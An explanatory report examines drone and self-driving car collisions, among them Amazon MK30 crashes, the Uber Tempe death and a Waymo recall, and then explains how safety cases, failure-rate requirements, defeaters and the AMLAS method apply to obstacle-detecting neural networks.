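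Amazon told the NTSB that its crews scan for obstructions twice a day, in the morning and at about midday. At 06:58 the crane was on the site but not yet up. The next scan was due about four hours after the crane went up. If obstacles appear at random times between two scans five hours apart, they remain unrecorded for two and a half hours on average. One that appears just after the midday scan remains unrecorded until the next morning. More frequent scans would shorten these gaps but not eliminate them. Crews might have learned that this crane would go up by asking the builders about their plans for the day.

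An onboard system therefore has to deal with the obstacles that the scans miss. In early 2025, Amazon said its planning system draws flight paths around known obstacles such as buildings, bridges and power lines. In a separate description of the MK30, it said the drone uses machine learning to identify people, animals, obstacles and other aircraft. Amazon gave two uses for this ability, steering around objects such as clotheslines while descending to a delivery and deciding whether to evade other aircraft in flight, and neither covers a stationary crane on the cruising route.

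Other statements suggest wider protection. Amazon wrote that it had erected a crane in the drone's flight path as one of its tests, but did not give the result. The FAA's *Estimated Noise Levels for Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone* (2025), a consultant's report dated the month before the strikes, describes the drone as "independently safe" in a footnote.

The public evidence fits several explanations. The drones may not have been designed to detect stationary obstacles while cruising. The network may have missed the crane or detected it too late, or the planner may have kept to the route despite a detection. Poor visibility is an unlikely explanation, since the strikes happened in daylight and calm air with 10 miles of visibility.

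The crane was probably not too small to see, either. At the MK30's top speed of 32.6 m/s, a drone that needs 5 m of clearance, reacts in 0.2 s and accelerates sideways at 5 m/s² needs

5 + 32.6 × (0.2 + √(2 × 5/5)) ≈ 58 m

of warning to swerve. These are illustrative values, not the MK30's own. A boom one metre across would cover about 17 pixels at that distance, through a lens with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The thin cables discussed in the previous section cover less than one.

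An Amazon spokesperson said that an internal review had left the company "confident that there wasn't an issue with the drones" or their supporting technology (The Washington Times, 2025). The company still added visual inspections to look for moving obstructions such as cranes. If the drones did work as designed, the design relied on people to find the crane, because both drones flew into it in clear air. The NTSB's published text on the two strikes gives no probable cause, so there is no basis for blaming the network.

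### Why the second impact matters

A single strike could have come from a rare fault in one drone. A second drone hitting the same crane makes that much less likely. Suppose an engineer had been 90% confident that onboard detection would handle 99 in 100 encounters with a crane, and had given a 10% chance that it could not handle cranes at all. After one strike, the probability that it cannot handle them rises to

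0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 92%,

and after two strikes to 99.9%. The calculation treats the two encounters as independent, which they were not. The drones approached the same crane from the same direction within ten minutes, so the second strike reveals more about that crane on that route than about cranes in general. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, drew a similar conclusion. As FLYING reported, it told the FAA that two crashes into one obstacle within minutes pointed to a systemic problem.

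The second drone took off 7 minutes and 22 seconds after the first one's data stopped. A rule that halts departures along a route after an unexplained loss of contact would have prevented the second collision, regardless of what the onboard system could detect. NTSB Reports details the second drone's movements, but not when Amazon's staff learned of the first crash or whether they could have held the next flight.

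Both strikes led to battery fires. The NTSB lists no injuries, although a police officer told a local station that one person was treated for smoke inhalation.

### Crashes on the test range

Amazon had already lost MK30 drones at its test range in Pendleton, Oregon. On 16 December 2024, two of them cut power to their propellers and fell, one from 217 ft (66 m) and the other, four minutes later, from 183 ft (56 m). Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg story based on NTSB documents, attributes both crashes to false readings from lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light. The readings caused the software to register that the drones had landed.

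A software update is the established cause, but sources disagree about whether rain played a part. Bloomberg reported that the drones were flying through light rain and that the update had made their sensors easier for rain to confuse. FLYING, citing the NTSB's final report, wrote that there was no rain in the area that day. The probable cause statement reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* lists an improper altitude indication from a recent software update and does not mention rain.

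Three people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that a backup on the previous model might have prevented the crashes. The backup was a pair of metal prongs underneath that pushed in on contact with the ground. According to one of these people, that model's software accepted a landing only if two of the three sensors (the lidar and the two prongs) agreed. If so, a false lidar reading at 200 ft would not have been enough by itself. Engineers removed the prongs from the MK30. Amazon called the reporting misleading and said it had found other ways to replicate the removed sensors. It later said it now combines several sensor inputs so that one wrong lidar reading cannot cause an accident.

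Neither drone hit an obstacle in the air, and no published finding mentions a neural network. But like the crashes in Tolleson, these crashes show that drones with the same software in the same conditions can fail together, so a second drone offers no protection against a fault they share.

The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes a test on 21 February 2025 in which Amazon's staff put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above a hovering MK30 to test its contingency landing. The MK30 detected the drone above it, descended, and hit the cart. It came to rest, made an unplanned vertical climb, began to oscillate, and crashed. According to the full text in Adam Report's *Amazon MK30, N265PA, accident occurred on February 21, 2025* (2025), the probable cause was the drone's failure to maintain clearance from an obstacle, and Amazon reported no mechanical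 fault before the accident.

The MK30 correctly detected the other drone, but this led it to collide with the cart. A test that scored only the detection of the other drone would have counted this as a success. The NTSB does not state whether the MK30 also detected the cart. Perception was at fault if it missed the cart, and the planner was at fault if it chose a descent path that was not clear even though the cart had been detected.

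### An apartment block and two cables

On 4 February 2026 an Amazon MK30 drone hit the side of an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, and fell to the ground. According to BGR's *Amazon Drone Failed Miserably And Crashed Into An Apartment Building* (2026), Amazon said the drone was in vertical flight at the time. AVweb's *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building* reported that a resident who filmed the drone told a television station it seemed to move slowly towards the building before pieces fell. The fire department found minimal damage and no fire. Amazon apologised and said it was investigating, but neither report gives a cause.

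The building was much larger than a cable and, unlike the crane, was already standing before that morning. Amazon's route planning is supposed to keep clear of known buildings, so a detection failure alone would not explain why the drone was close enough to hit one. A wrong position estimate, a gust or a failing motor could have taken it off its route. A glass or featureless wall could also have been hard for its cameras to detect. Without the flight data, outsiders cannot tell which of these contributed to the collision.

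On 18 November 2025, an Amazon MK30 delivery drone in Waco, Texas, clipped a thin overhead internet cable as it climbed away from a customer's garden. It then made what Amazon calls a safe contingent landing, an automatic descent to a clear spot. Amazon told FOX Business (*Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable*) that it had reported the strike to the FAA. The NTSB did not investigate.

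A year later, on 20 November 2026, an MK30 in Huntington Woods, Michigan, hit a fibre-optic cable just after a delivery. Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage* quotes the customer, Jim Brennan, who realised that the drone was under a wire and about to rise into it. The drone lost a propeller and came down on a neighbour's garage. According to the FAA's preliminary entry, the drone also became entangled in power lines. Amazon said that the drone "landed on a resident's garage" and that nobody was hurt. The FAA is investigating. In the days after the crash, the NTSB had not decided whether to investigate.

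The public accounts do not explain how the drone missed the cable on the way down and then hit it. In the FAA's description of an MK30 delivery, the drone descends, releases the package from about 13 ft (4 m) and climbs vertically. If this drone had descended and climbed vertically over the same point, it would have hit the cable on the way down, so it must have descended at a slant, moved sideways while low, or drifted during the climb. Amazon describes how the MK30 avoids obstacles during the descent and looks at what is below it, but neither description covers a cable overhead. In WXYZ's *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*, Michael Healander, whose company helps to coordinate drone traffic, said that some locations are not mapped well enough and suggested more detection on the aircraft itself.

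Amazon described such incidents as extremely rare. It said that its drone service, Prime Air, makes nearly 6,000 deliveries a day and had made hundreds of thousands in 2026. If the total was at least 200,000, the two collisions in Richardson and Huntington Woods amount to at most one per 100,000 deliveries. At the current pace, a rate of one per 100,000 would mean a collision about every 17 days.

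Two is also only a minimum. The FAA told WXYZ that operators must report incidents involving serious injury or more than $500 of property damage, not counting damage to the drone. A drone that clips a branch and damages only itself falls below that threshold. Sources familiar with the programme also told the station that the Huntington Woods emergency was not Prime Air's first in Michigan. Amazon has not confirmed this.

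### The 2018 death in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* records that the road was dry and lit. The car was not part of a commercial service, but investigators could reconstruct what its software did second by second. Nobody has published such a reconstruction for the Tolleson drones.

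The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It tracked her until the crash but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to the NTSB summary quoted by Bus & Motorcoach News. Smart Cities Dive reported that the software changed its label for her several times and had no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

A wrong label need not have been fatal, because a car can brake for a moving object without knowing what it is. The greater problem was what the software did after each change. As the article *Blind Spot* explains, it reset the tracking every time. A tracker estimates velocity from successive positions:

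velocity = (new position − old position) / time between them

If the software discards an object's old position, it cannot detect that the object is moving. A person walking at 1.4 m/s covers 2.8 m in two seconds, most of the width of a traffic lane, but a tracker that has just restarted has no record of the movement.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the car planned to swerve around an object it had classified as stationary. It then reclassified the object as a moving bicycle on a collision course and cancelled the manoeuvre. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact.

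Uber had also disabled the car's emergency steering and braking because they behaved erratically. To avoid false alarms, the software delayed its response for one second while it checked whether the danger was real. Volvo's factory-fitted automatic braking was off whenever the computer was driving. The car warned its operator only about 0.2 seconds before impact.

The stopping-distance formula helps to separate the effects of these faults. At 40 mph (17.9 m/s), with a 0.5 s delay and firm braking of 7 m/s², a car needs about 32 m to stop. The car was about 100 m away when the software first detected the woman, but only about 21 m away with 1.2 seconds left, too close to stop. Full braking after a further 0.2 s would still have cut the impact speed to about 19 mph. So the car missed its chance to stop because the software lost the tracking history, and suppressing the braking then ruled out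 a much slower impact.

The NTSB's *Highway Accident Report* gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system. The operator had been looking down at a mobile phone. Uber's safety arrangements were also weak. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, and the unit running the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan, according to Fortune (2019).

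Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the woman and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is the company's own claim, and its engineers already knew the details of the crash. It is useful evidence that they fixed this particular fault, but much weaker evidence of how the software would handle other unusual encounters.

### Waymo's chains and gates

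In May 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled about 1,200 vehicles after low-speed collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. Nobody was hurt. The remedy was a software update that Waymo had already installed across the fleet. A later recall, which the NTSB mentions in connection with incidents around school buses in Austin, was for a separate problem.

Chains and gates can cause problems for a vehicle's perception system, map and planner at once. A chain across a driveway is thin and sags between its posts, so a perception system may detect the posts and treat the space between them as free. A gate is easier to detect, but it may be open one day and closed the next, so a map that marks the driveway as passable is sometimes wrong. A planner may also discount a faint detection to avoid braking unnecessarily, as Uber's software did in a more extreme way.

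The remedy was a software update, which suggests that the existing sensors could detect enough of these barriers. This does not show whether Waymo's engineers retrained a network, changed how the planner treats uncertain detections, or corrected map data. Low speed probably explains why no one was injured, but a person standing behind such a barrier would have had less protection than the passengers.

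### Which link failed

To attribute a collision to a network, an investigator needs the sensor data from the last few seconds, the network's output for that data, and the planner's response. If the obstacle appears in the sensor data but not in the output, the network missed it. If it appears in the output and the vehicle carries on, the fault is in a later stage of the system. No such record is public for the MK30's collisions in service. In the table, "established" covers official findings and recorded facts, and the last column lists what the available evidence cannot settle.

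| Event | Link that failed, as far as established | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Pendleton, December 2024 | Sensor data and the software that interpreted them, after an update | Whether rain contributed |
| Pendleton, February 2025 | Clearance from the cart during an avoidance manoeuvre | Network or planner |
| Tolleson, October 2025 | Procedure and map: nobody recorded the crane, and the second drone still took off | Whether onboard detection was meant to cover a crane, and what it reported |
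| Waco, November 2025 | Clearance from a cable during the climb | Map, sensor, network or planner |
| Richardson, February 2026 | None | Every link, including position and flight control |
| Huntington Woods, November 2026 | Clearance from a cable during the climb | Map, sensor, network or planner |
| Tempe, March 2018 | Classification, tracking, planner and human supervision | How much each contributed to the death |
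| Waymo recall, May 2025 | Software that handled chains and gates | Map, network or planner |

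## What must a safety case for the network show?

The collisions in Tolleson involved more than the onboard software, so a safety case starts with the whole vehicle. Its first claim is that the vehicle is acceptably safe. This claim is broken into smaller ones until they reach a testable requirement on the network.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of something. Evidence is an artefact, such as a set of test results, that establishes facts people can trust. An argument is the rule that links the evidence to the claim. A safety case also includes the context, which fixes what a claim covers, and assumptions, which it relies on without proof. A claim such as "the drone detects trees in time to stop" may be true at 5 m/s and false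 at 15 m/s, so the context needs to include a speed.

Many engineers draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard set of symbols. A rectangle holds a goal, which is the GSN term for a claim, and a parallelogram holds the strategy for dividing a goal into smaller ones. Circles hold evidence, and rounded shapes hold context and assumptions. A diamond marks a goal that still needs support. In text form, part of a case for an imaginary delivery drone could look like this:

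- G1 (goal): The drone is acceptably safe when it makes deliveries in the town.
  - C1 (context): Daylight, no fog, at most 15 m/s, and a list of obstacle types.
  - C2 (context): "Acceptably safe" includes at most 10⁻⁶ collisions per flight hour.
  - S1 (strategy): Argue over each hazard in turn.
    - G2 (goal): The drone stays within the collision limit when an obstacle is missing from its map.
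      - A1 (assumption): The drone has 0.1 such encounters per flight hour.
      - G3 (goal): The network fails in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters.
        - E1 (evidence): Results of encounter tests.
      - G4 (goal): The fallback controller prevents a collision in 99% of the encounters in which the network fails. (Needs support)
    - G5 (goal): The drone can land safely if its battery fails. (Needs support)

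The notation shows that G2 depends on A1, G3 and G4 together, but it does not help anyone decide whether they are true. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* that GSN deals with the structure of an argument more than the quality of its evidence, and that some teams draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made.

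### NASA's case for the Swift aircraft

Denney, Pai and Pohl (2011), in *Automating the Generation of Heterogeneous Aviation Safety Cases*, built part of a safety case for the Swift, an electric unmanned aircraft with a conventional autopilot. Their top claim was that the Swift is safe for a specified site, weather, mission and configuration. They took an initial list of hazards from an earlier aircraft, added more by brainstorming and reading the design documents, and rated hazards by likelihood and severity. They rated a failure of the autopilot's control module "probable" and "major", which they treated as unacceptable, so they required a failsafe autopilot to take control within a specified time after the aircraft detects such a failure. Their ratings were placeholders, which they say do not reflect the Swift's actual risk.

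They then traced one line of argument from hazards during descent down to failures of the avionics, then to the software, the autopilot, its control module, and finally the calculation that sets the ailerons, the wing surfaces that roll the aircraft. Because the code for that calculation follows a mathematical specification, a program could check the code by formal proof, and the team generated the lowest part of the safety case automatically from the result.

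This line of argument fails near the bottom for a neural network. Denney and colleagues could treat incorrect autopilot behaviour as unsafe because they had a specification of correct behaviour, but no formula gives the correct output for every image of a wire. Lee and colleagues argue more broadly that classical safety cases depend on precise specifications, known hazards and predictable components, and that AI systems undermine all three. They write mainly about generative AI, which suppliers can change without notice. A drone's network with fixed weights is more predictable, since it normally gives the same output for the same input, but it still lacks a specification. Its requirement therefore has to state how often the network may fail, and in what circumstances.

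### Choosing the acceptable risk

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues, 2022) sets out a method for building a safety case, from the concept of a vehicle down to requirements on its subsystems. It leaves the definition of "sufficiently safe" to others, and gives an example of how hard it is to agree on one. The UK Law Commission asked the public whether a driverless car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no at-fault accidents, or safer than the average driver. No option won a majority.

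Safety engineers often combine a fixed limit on risk with a duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The limit rules out a drone that still hits people too often after its developer has done everything practicable. The duty requires simple precautions, such as asking builders when a crane will go up, even if the drone already meets the limit. Another option is to compare the drone with the van it replaces, but the drone puts different people at risk, including those in gardens under its route.

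The limit also needs a unit. For the Swift, the range safety officer calculates expected casualties from the probability of an impact, the area the aircraft could hit, how well protected people are, and the population density. The officer typically starts from a limit of 10⁻⁶ casualties per flight hour and works back to the highest population density the aircraft may fly over. The developers could therefore rely mostly on keeping the aircraft within a safe area, and according to Denney and colleagues they played down the software. A delivery drone has to fly where its customers live, so its safety case depends more on its software.

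The worked example here limits collisions to 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is stricter than limiting casualties to the same rate. If one collision in ten injures someone, a limit of 10⁻⁶ casualties per hour would permit 10⁻⁵ collisions per hour. For a service with 6,000 flights a day, each lasting an assumed ten minutes, the collision limit allows about one collision every 1,000 days. Two collisions in 200,000 such flights, a rate like the one estimated earlier for Amazon in 2026, would be 60 times the limit.

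### From the operating domain to an unsafe output

Next, the developer writes down the operational design domain. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, the description for an office robot has to include what the doors are made of, because a laser scanner may not detect a translucent one. For a drone, the description should distinguish glass buildings from brick ones and give a minimum thickness for wires. Too much detail, however, produces more combinations than anyone can analyse.

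The domain also contains situations that nobody has thought of, such as a crane that goes up on a mapped route between two scans. These are dangerous because the developer has prepared no response to them. Hawkins and colleagues also require an argument for what happens outside the domain, since a drone that takes off in clear air can still meet fog on the way.

One way to find hazards is to compare what is really there, what the system believes is there, and what the system then does. The original example is a robot with an object in its path. The table applies the same comparison to a drone.

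| Obstacle on the path | Network reports it | Drone's action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Turns away in time | Safe |
| Yes | Yes | Slows but keeps going | Collision at lower speed |
| Yes | No | Keeps going | Collision |
| No | Yes | Brakes or swerves | Usually harmless, but may hit something else |
| No | No | Keeps going | Safe |

Hawkins and colleagues define a hazardous scenario by the situation and the vehicle's decision, and treat a wrong belief as only a possible cause. "The drone keeps flying towards a tree" is hazardous whether the network missed the tree or the planner failed to act on its report. This definition keeps an analyst from blaming the network too early. But the table's yes-or-no columns hide some of the unsafe outputs described earlier. If the network reports the tree at twice its true distance, or half a second late, the output still counts as "yes".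 An analyst needs separate rows for wrong distance, late output and flicker.

The developer then writes a requirement for the whole vehicle, for example that it must stop or turn with at least 4.5 m of clearance, and derives requirements from it for the map, the network, the planner and the fallback controller. At every step, the developer must show that the derived requirements preserve the purpose of the one they came from. When a requirement applies to a component built with machine learning, the developer moves from SACE to a companion method, AMLAS, which covers the evidence for that component.

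### Why "97% accuracy" is not a safety requirement

If the developer turns "avoid obstacles" into "the network shall be 97% accurate", the purpose is lost, because it is unclear what the 97% measures. If it is the share of frames classified correctly, a useless network can pass. With 0.1 encounters per hour, each lasting ten seconds, an obstacle is on or near the path for an average of one second per hour. A network that never reported an obstacle would be right in 99.97% of frames.

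Counting encounters is better but still insufficient. Detecting an obstacle at 10 m counts the same as detecting it at 50 m, although a drone flying at 15 m/s has enough room to stop only at the longer distance. A network can also have a high average if it detects every building but misses half the cables. The figure is not derived from a limit on risk, so a reader cannot tell whether 97% is too low or higher than necessary.

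A requirement can also describe the conditions a network must handle without setting a measurable threshold. *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* (Barker, Groom and Hussain, 2025) works through part of the assurance of a ship's collision-avoidance network. It requires the network to correctly identify "diverse object types, unpredictable behaviours, and variable weather and sea states". From this it derives useful conditions on the training data, such as coverage of weather types and independent checks of the labels. But the requirement gives no required detection range and no tolerable failure rate, so a tester could not pass or fail the network against it.

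For the delivery drone, a testable requirement could read:

> In daylight without fog, at up to 15 m/s, the network shall report any building, tree, crane, pole or cable at least 5 mm thick within 5 m of the planned path before the drone comes within 30 m of it, with the distance correct to within 10%. It shall keep reporting the obstacle until the drone has stopped or passed it. It may fail to do so in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters.

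The 30 m consists of 25.5 m to stop, including the distance travelled in the 0.2 s allowed for the planner and brakes, and 4.5 m of clearance. A 10% error at that distance is 3 m, which is less than the clearance.

The camera and network will probably not meet this requirement for cables, because at 30 m a 5 mm cable covers about a sixth of a pixel through the lens assumed earlier. The developer can fit another sensor, map the cables and keep the drone away from them, or slow the drone down. Hawkins and colleagues describe a reduced operating domain, meaning tighter limits under certain conditions. Their example is a shuttle that loses its long-range sensors and continues at low speed. A drone could fly at less than 6 m/s wherever there may be unmapped cables.

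### Where the 1 in 1,000 comes from

Let r be the number of encounters per flight hour, p the probability that the network fails in an encounter, and c the share of those failures that the fallback controller catches. Then

collisions per hour = r × p × (1 − c)

With r = 0.1, c = 0.99 and a limit of 10⁻⁶ collisions per hour,

p ≤ 10⁻⁶ / (0.1 × 0.01) = 10⁻³

so the network may fail in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters. A network that succeeded in 97% of encounters would cause 0.1 × 0.03 × 0.01 = 3 × 10⁻⁵ collisions per hour, 30 times the limit.

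The arithmetic is simple but depends on many assumptions. The table lists each assumption and the effect of changing it alone.

| Assumption | If it is wrong |
|---|---|
| The network's failures may use the whole collision limit | If motor faults, position errors and other causes use 90% of it, the network may fail in only 1 in 10,000 encounters |
| The drone has 0.1 encounters per hour | With one encounter in every ten-minute flight, the figure becomes 1 in 60,000 |
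| The fallback catches 99% of the network's failures, not just 99% of all encounters | At 90%, it becomes 1 in 10,000, and with no catches at all, 1 in 100,000 |
| Every failure that the fallback misses ends in a collision | This is pessimistic. If half miss the obstacle by luck, it becomes 1 in 500 |
| The fallback's own manoeuvres are safe | If 1 in 100 ends in a collision, it becomes about 1 in 2,000 |
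| The drone always avoids an obstacle that the network reports properly | If the planner fails in 1 in 100,000 encounters and nothing catches it, those failures use the whole limit |
| False alarms cause no collisions | If 1 in 10,000 needless manoeuvres hits something, one such manoeuvre every 100 hours uses the whole limit |
| The tests contain the same mix of encounters as service | If cables make up 5% of real encounters and the network misses 1 in 50 of them, cables use the whole allowance |
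| The drone stays inside its operational design domain | If 1% of encounters happen in fog and the network misses half of those, the failures are five times the allowance |
| All collisions matter equally | A limit meant to protect people needs a separate estimate of injuries per collision |
| The estimates of r and c are exact | If encounters and uncaught failures are both twice as frequent as estimated, it becomes 1 in 4,000 |
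| The network in flight is the one that the developer tested, on working hardware | The test results may not apply |

The encounter rate and the fallback deserve the most attention, because modest changes in either can tighten the requirement tenfold or more. Whether a fallback can catch 99% of failures depends largely on whether the same obstacle makes both systems fail. The definition of an encounter must also stay the same throughout. If the developer counts only obstacles within 5 m of the path when estimating r, the tests must exclude easier ones 20 m to the side.

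The table omits the assumption that failures do not cluster, because the calculation does not need it. Failures can cluster, as in Tolleson, without changing the average number of collisions per hour, so a safety case also needs a rule for halting launches. A developer following SACE would not arrive at such a rule, because SACE covers a single vehicle before it enters service and leaves operational safety management to other guidance.

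Success rates per flight, such as those in *ClearNav*, cannot show that a network meets the 1 in 1,000 requirement, because a vehicle passes many obstacles on each flight.

### The case against safety cases

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been completed the year before. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the official review of the disaster, describes how that safety case was produced in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. The original manufacturers wrote it without involving anyone who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base. They left 40% of the risks open or poorly mitigated, including the one that destroyed the aircraft, but the safety case was still signed off during a slide presentation.

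The review, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, calls the document "a lamentable job from start to finish". The document took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000. Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years.

Haddon-Cave lists a dozen common faults in military safety cases, among them excessive length, obscure language, equal attention to trivial and catastrophic hazards, and audits that check the process instead of the content. Many were already familiar from Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. He also warns that a Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) diagram can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because its top goal states that the system is safe, and he has seen diagrams that were yards long.

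Nancy Leveson, a system safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects more generally that people whose task is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and discount evidence that it isn't, a habit known as confirmation bias. She argues that analysts should instead look for ways the system could become unsafe.

This can easily happen with the calculation above. Suppose tests show that the network fails in 1 in 300 encounters, more than three times the allowance. The team can retrain the network, slow the drone down, or raise the estimated success rate of the fallback from 99% to 99.7%. The new estimate brings the calculated collision rate back to the limit without any change to the drone, and a team under pressure to launch may find reasons to believe it.

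### Defeaters and independent review

Haddon-Cave would keep safety cases, which he calls invaluable, but recommends short "risk cases" written in-house with the people who operate and maintain the aircraft. He also agrees with John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York that the people writing a safety case should argue that the risks are under control, not that the system is safe. Kelly adds that a safety case needs someone with the skill to challenge its assumptions as well as someone to write it. For a drone's network, that reviewer should have the raw flight data and be free to choose new test encounters, because a reviewer who sees only the finished document can check little beyond its consistency.

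Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes challenges to the argument part of the safety case. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the people writing the case record defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient, and must either answer each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The method also limits each step of the argument to one of five types: making a claim more specific, replacing it with an equivalent or more useful one, splitting it into smaller claims, calculating, or attaching evidence. Side claims justify each step. The derivation of 1 in 1,000 is a calculation step, and most rows of the assumptions table would become its side claims.

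Goal G4, for example, is that the fallback catches 99% of the network's failures. A reviewer might record the defeater "a thin cable is invisible to both the network's camera and the fallback's range sensor". The team could answer it with test flights towards cables, a different sensor or a lower speed. If it did none of these, G4 would remain unresolved for cables, and the team could no longer decide privately to raise the estimate to 99.7%.

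This is an improvement because it makes searching for faults part of the job and records who dismissed a doubt and why. But it does not remove the bias, since the same team can write weak defeaters and then refute them. Nor can anyone write a defeater for a problem they have not imagined. Chen and colleagues, who support the method, list confirmation bias, handling defeaters in practice and measuring confidence among its remaining weaknesses. The method is also meant to produce confidence that no credible new information would overturn, which is a very high standard for a network in open air, where an unfamiliar obstacle may turn up on any flight.

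The objection about paperwork is harder to answer. To avoid gaps, Chen and colleagues divide the case into three phases, split each phase by its development lifecycle, and examine each part under six headings borrowed from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. They supply spreadsheet templates to make this manageable. Such a checklist may well reveal missing topics, but it also encourages the long, uniform documents that Haddon-Cave criticised.

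Defeaters alone would probably not have saved the Nimrod. Its safety case had left several risks unresolved, including the fatal one, and the people in charge accepted it anyway. They could have done the same with an open defeater. The method needs a rule that the drone does not fly while a serious defeater is open, and a reviewer who has the authority to enforce that rule and does not answer to the people responsible for the launch date.

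## What evidence fills a safety case for an obstacle detector?

In the example safety case for a delivery drone, the claim that the network fails in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters was supported only by a set of encounter tests. A reviewer would ask who chose the encounters, whether the network had trained on similar ones, and whether the drone's computer produces the same outputs as the laboratory computer. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, organises the evidence needed to answer such questions. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into six stages: scope, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. At each stage, the developers collect evidence and fill in a Goal Structuring Notation template for that part of the argument.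 If the evidence is not sufficient, they return to an earlier stage.

SMIRK, an emergency-braking system for a simulated car, is a public example that covers all six. When the car's radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. If it does, a second network checks that the object resembles the training examples, and hand-written rules exclude impossible detections such as flying pedestrians. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes as hard as it can. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published the code, the images and all 34 documents and results that AMLAS calls for. The car is not an unmanned vehicle, because a driver does everything except the emergency braking, but the network does much the same job as an unmanned vehicle's obstacle detector.

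### Scope

The developers first have to argue that the network's safety requirements are right for its environment. They derive these requirements from the hazard analysis of the whole vehicle, so the argument fails if that analysis or the description of the environment is incomplete.

SMIRK's operational design domain is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

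A workshop identified two hazards: SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. The team rated a miss as more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake, whereas nobody in the car can counteract a sudden false stop. These ratings help to explain why SMIRK has an extra network that can only prevent braking. In a driverless car, no driver could brake after a miss, so the controllability rating for a miss would be wrong and the design would need rethinking.

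RISE, the Swedish research institute that maintains SMIRK's code, states that the safety case covers only the problems that machine learning introduces. It depends on the rest of the car's development meeting ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in road-vehicle electronics, and it provides no assurance of third-party tools. RISE forbids using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

### Requirements

The developers then turn the vehicle's requirements into numbers that a tester can check, and must argue that those numbers leave out nothing important. Paterson and colleagues work through a stop-sign detector. As in the drone example, they start from a tolerable failure rate and the number of encounters, then consider how many video frames show each sign. Under their illustrative requirements, the network must detect a sign in 95% of frames within 80 m, report a non-existent one in fewer than 1% of frames,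 and place signs to within 1.2 m.

Paterson and colleagues then replace all three limits with one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This is convenient for the people training the network, but a single score can hide missed signs, because the network might make up for them with accurately placed boxes. They therefore require a justification that the single score preserves the original limits. Providing that justification may be harder in practice than testing the three limits directly.

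SMIRK keeps its limits separate. For objects that the radar expects the car to hit within four seconds, the network must:

- identify pedestrians within 80 m with an accuracy of 93%;
- miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 m;
- produce false positives in no more than 0.1% of images within 80 m;
- miss a pedestrian at most once in five consecutive images, in 99% of such sequences;
- place the pedestrian within 50 cm of the true position;
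- process at least 10 images a second.

It must also do this whatever the pedestrian's size, appearance or upright pose. The 80 m distance is reasonable, since a car at 70 km/h covers 78 m in four seconds. The 93% figure is less well justified. Borg and colleagues took it from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked that SMIRK could achieve it. Like the 97% figure in the previous section, it was not derived from any limit on risk.

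The false-positive limit has a similar gap. At ten images a second, a limit of 0.1% allows 36 false positives an hour if the network runs continuously. SMIRK runs the network only after a radar alert, so the true figure must be much lower, but the safety case contains no estimate of how often the radar raises an alert for something other than a pedestrian.

The evidence that these requirements are adequate comes from a formal inspection. Reviewers from the partner organisations read the document separately, each from an assigned point of view, then met to compare findings. The inspection added the requirements on size and appearance.

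### Data

A network learns from data what a specification would otherwise define, so its developers have to argue that the data are good enough. AMLAS has four criteria for the data: relevance to the operating environment, completeness, accuracy and balance between classes. In the stop-sign example, the team has German images for a car that will drive in Britain, so it must remove the signs that are irrelevant there. It also finds too few images with heavy rain, so it adds synthetic ones.

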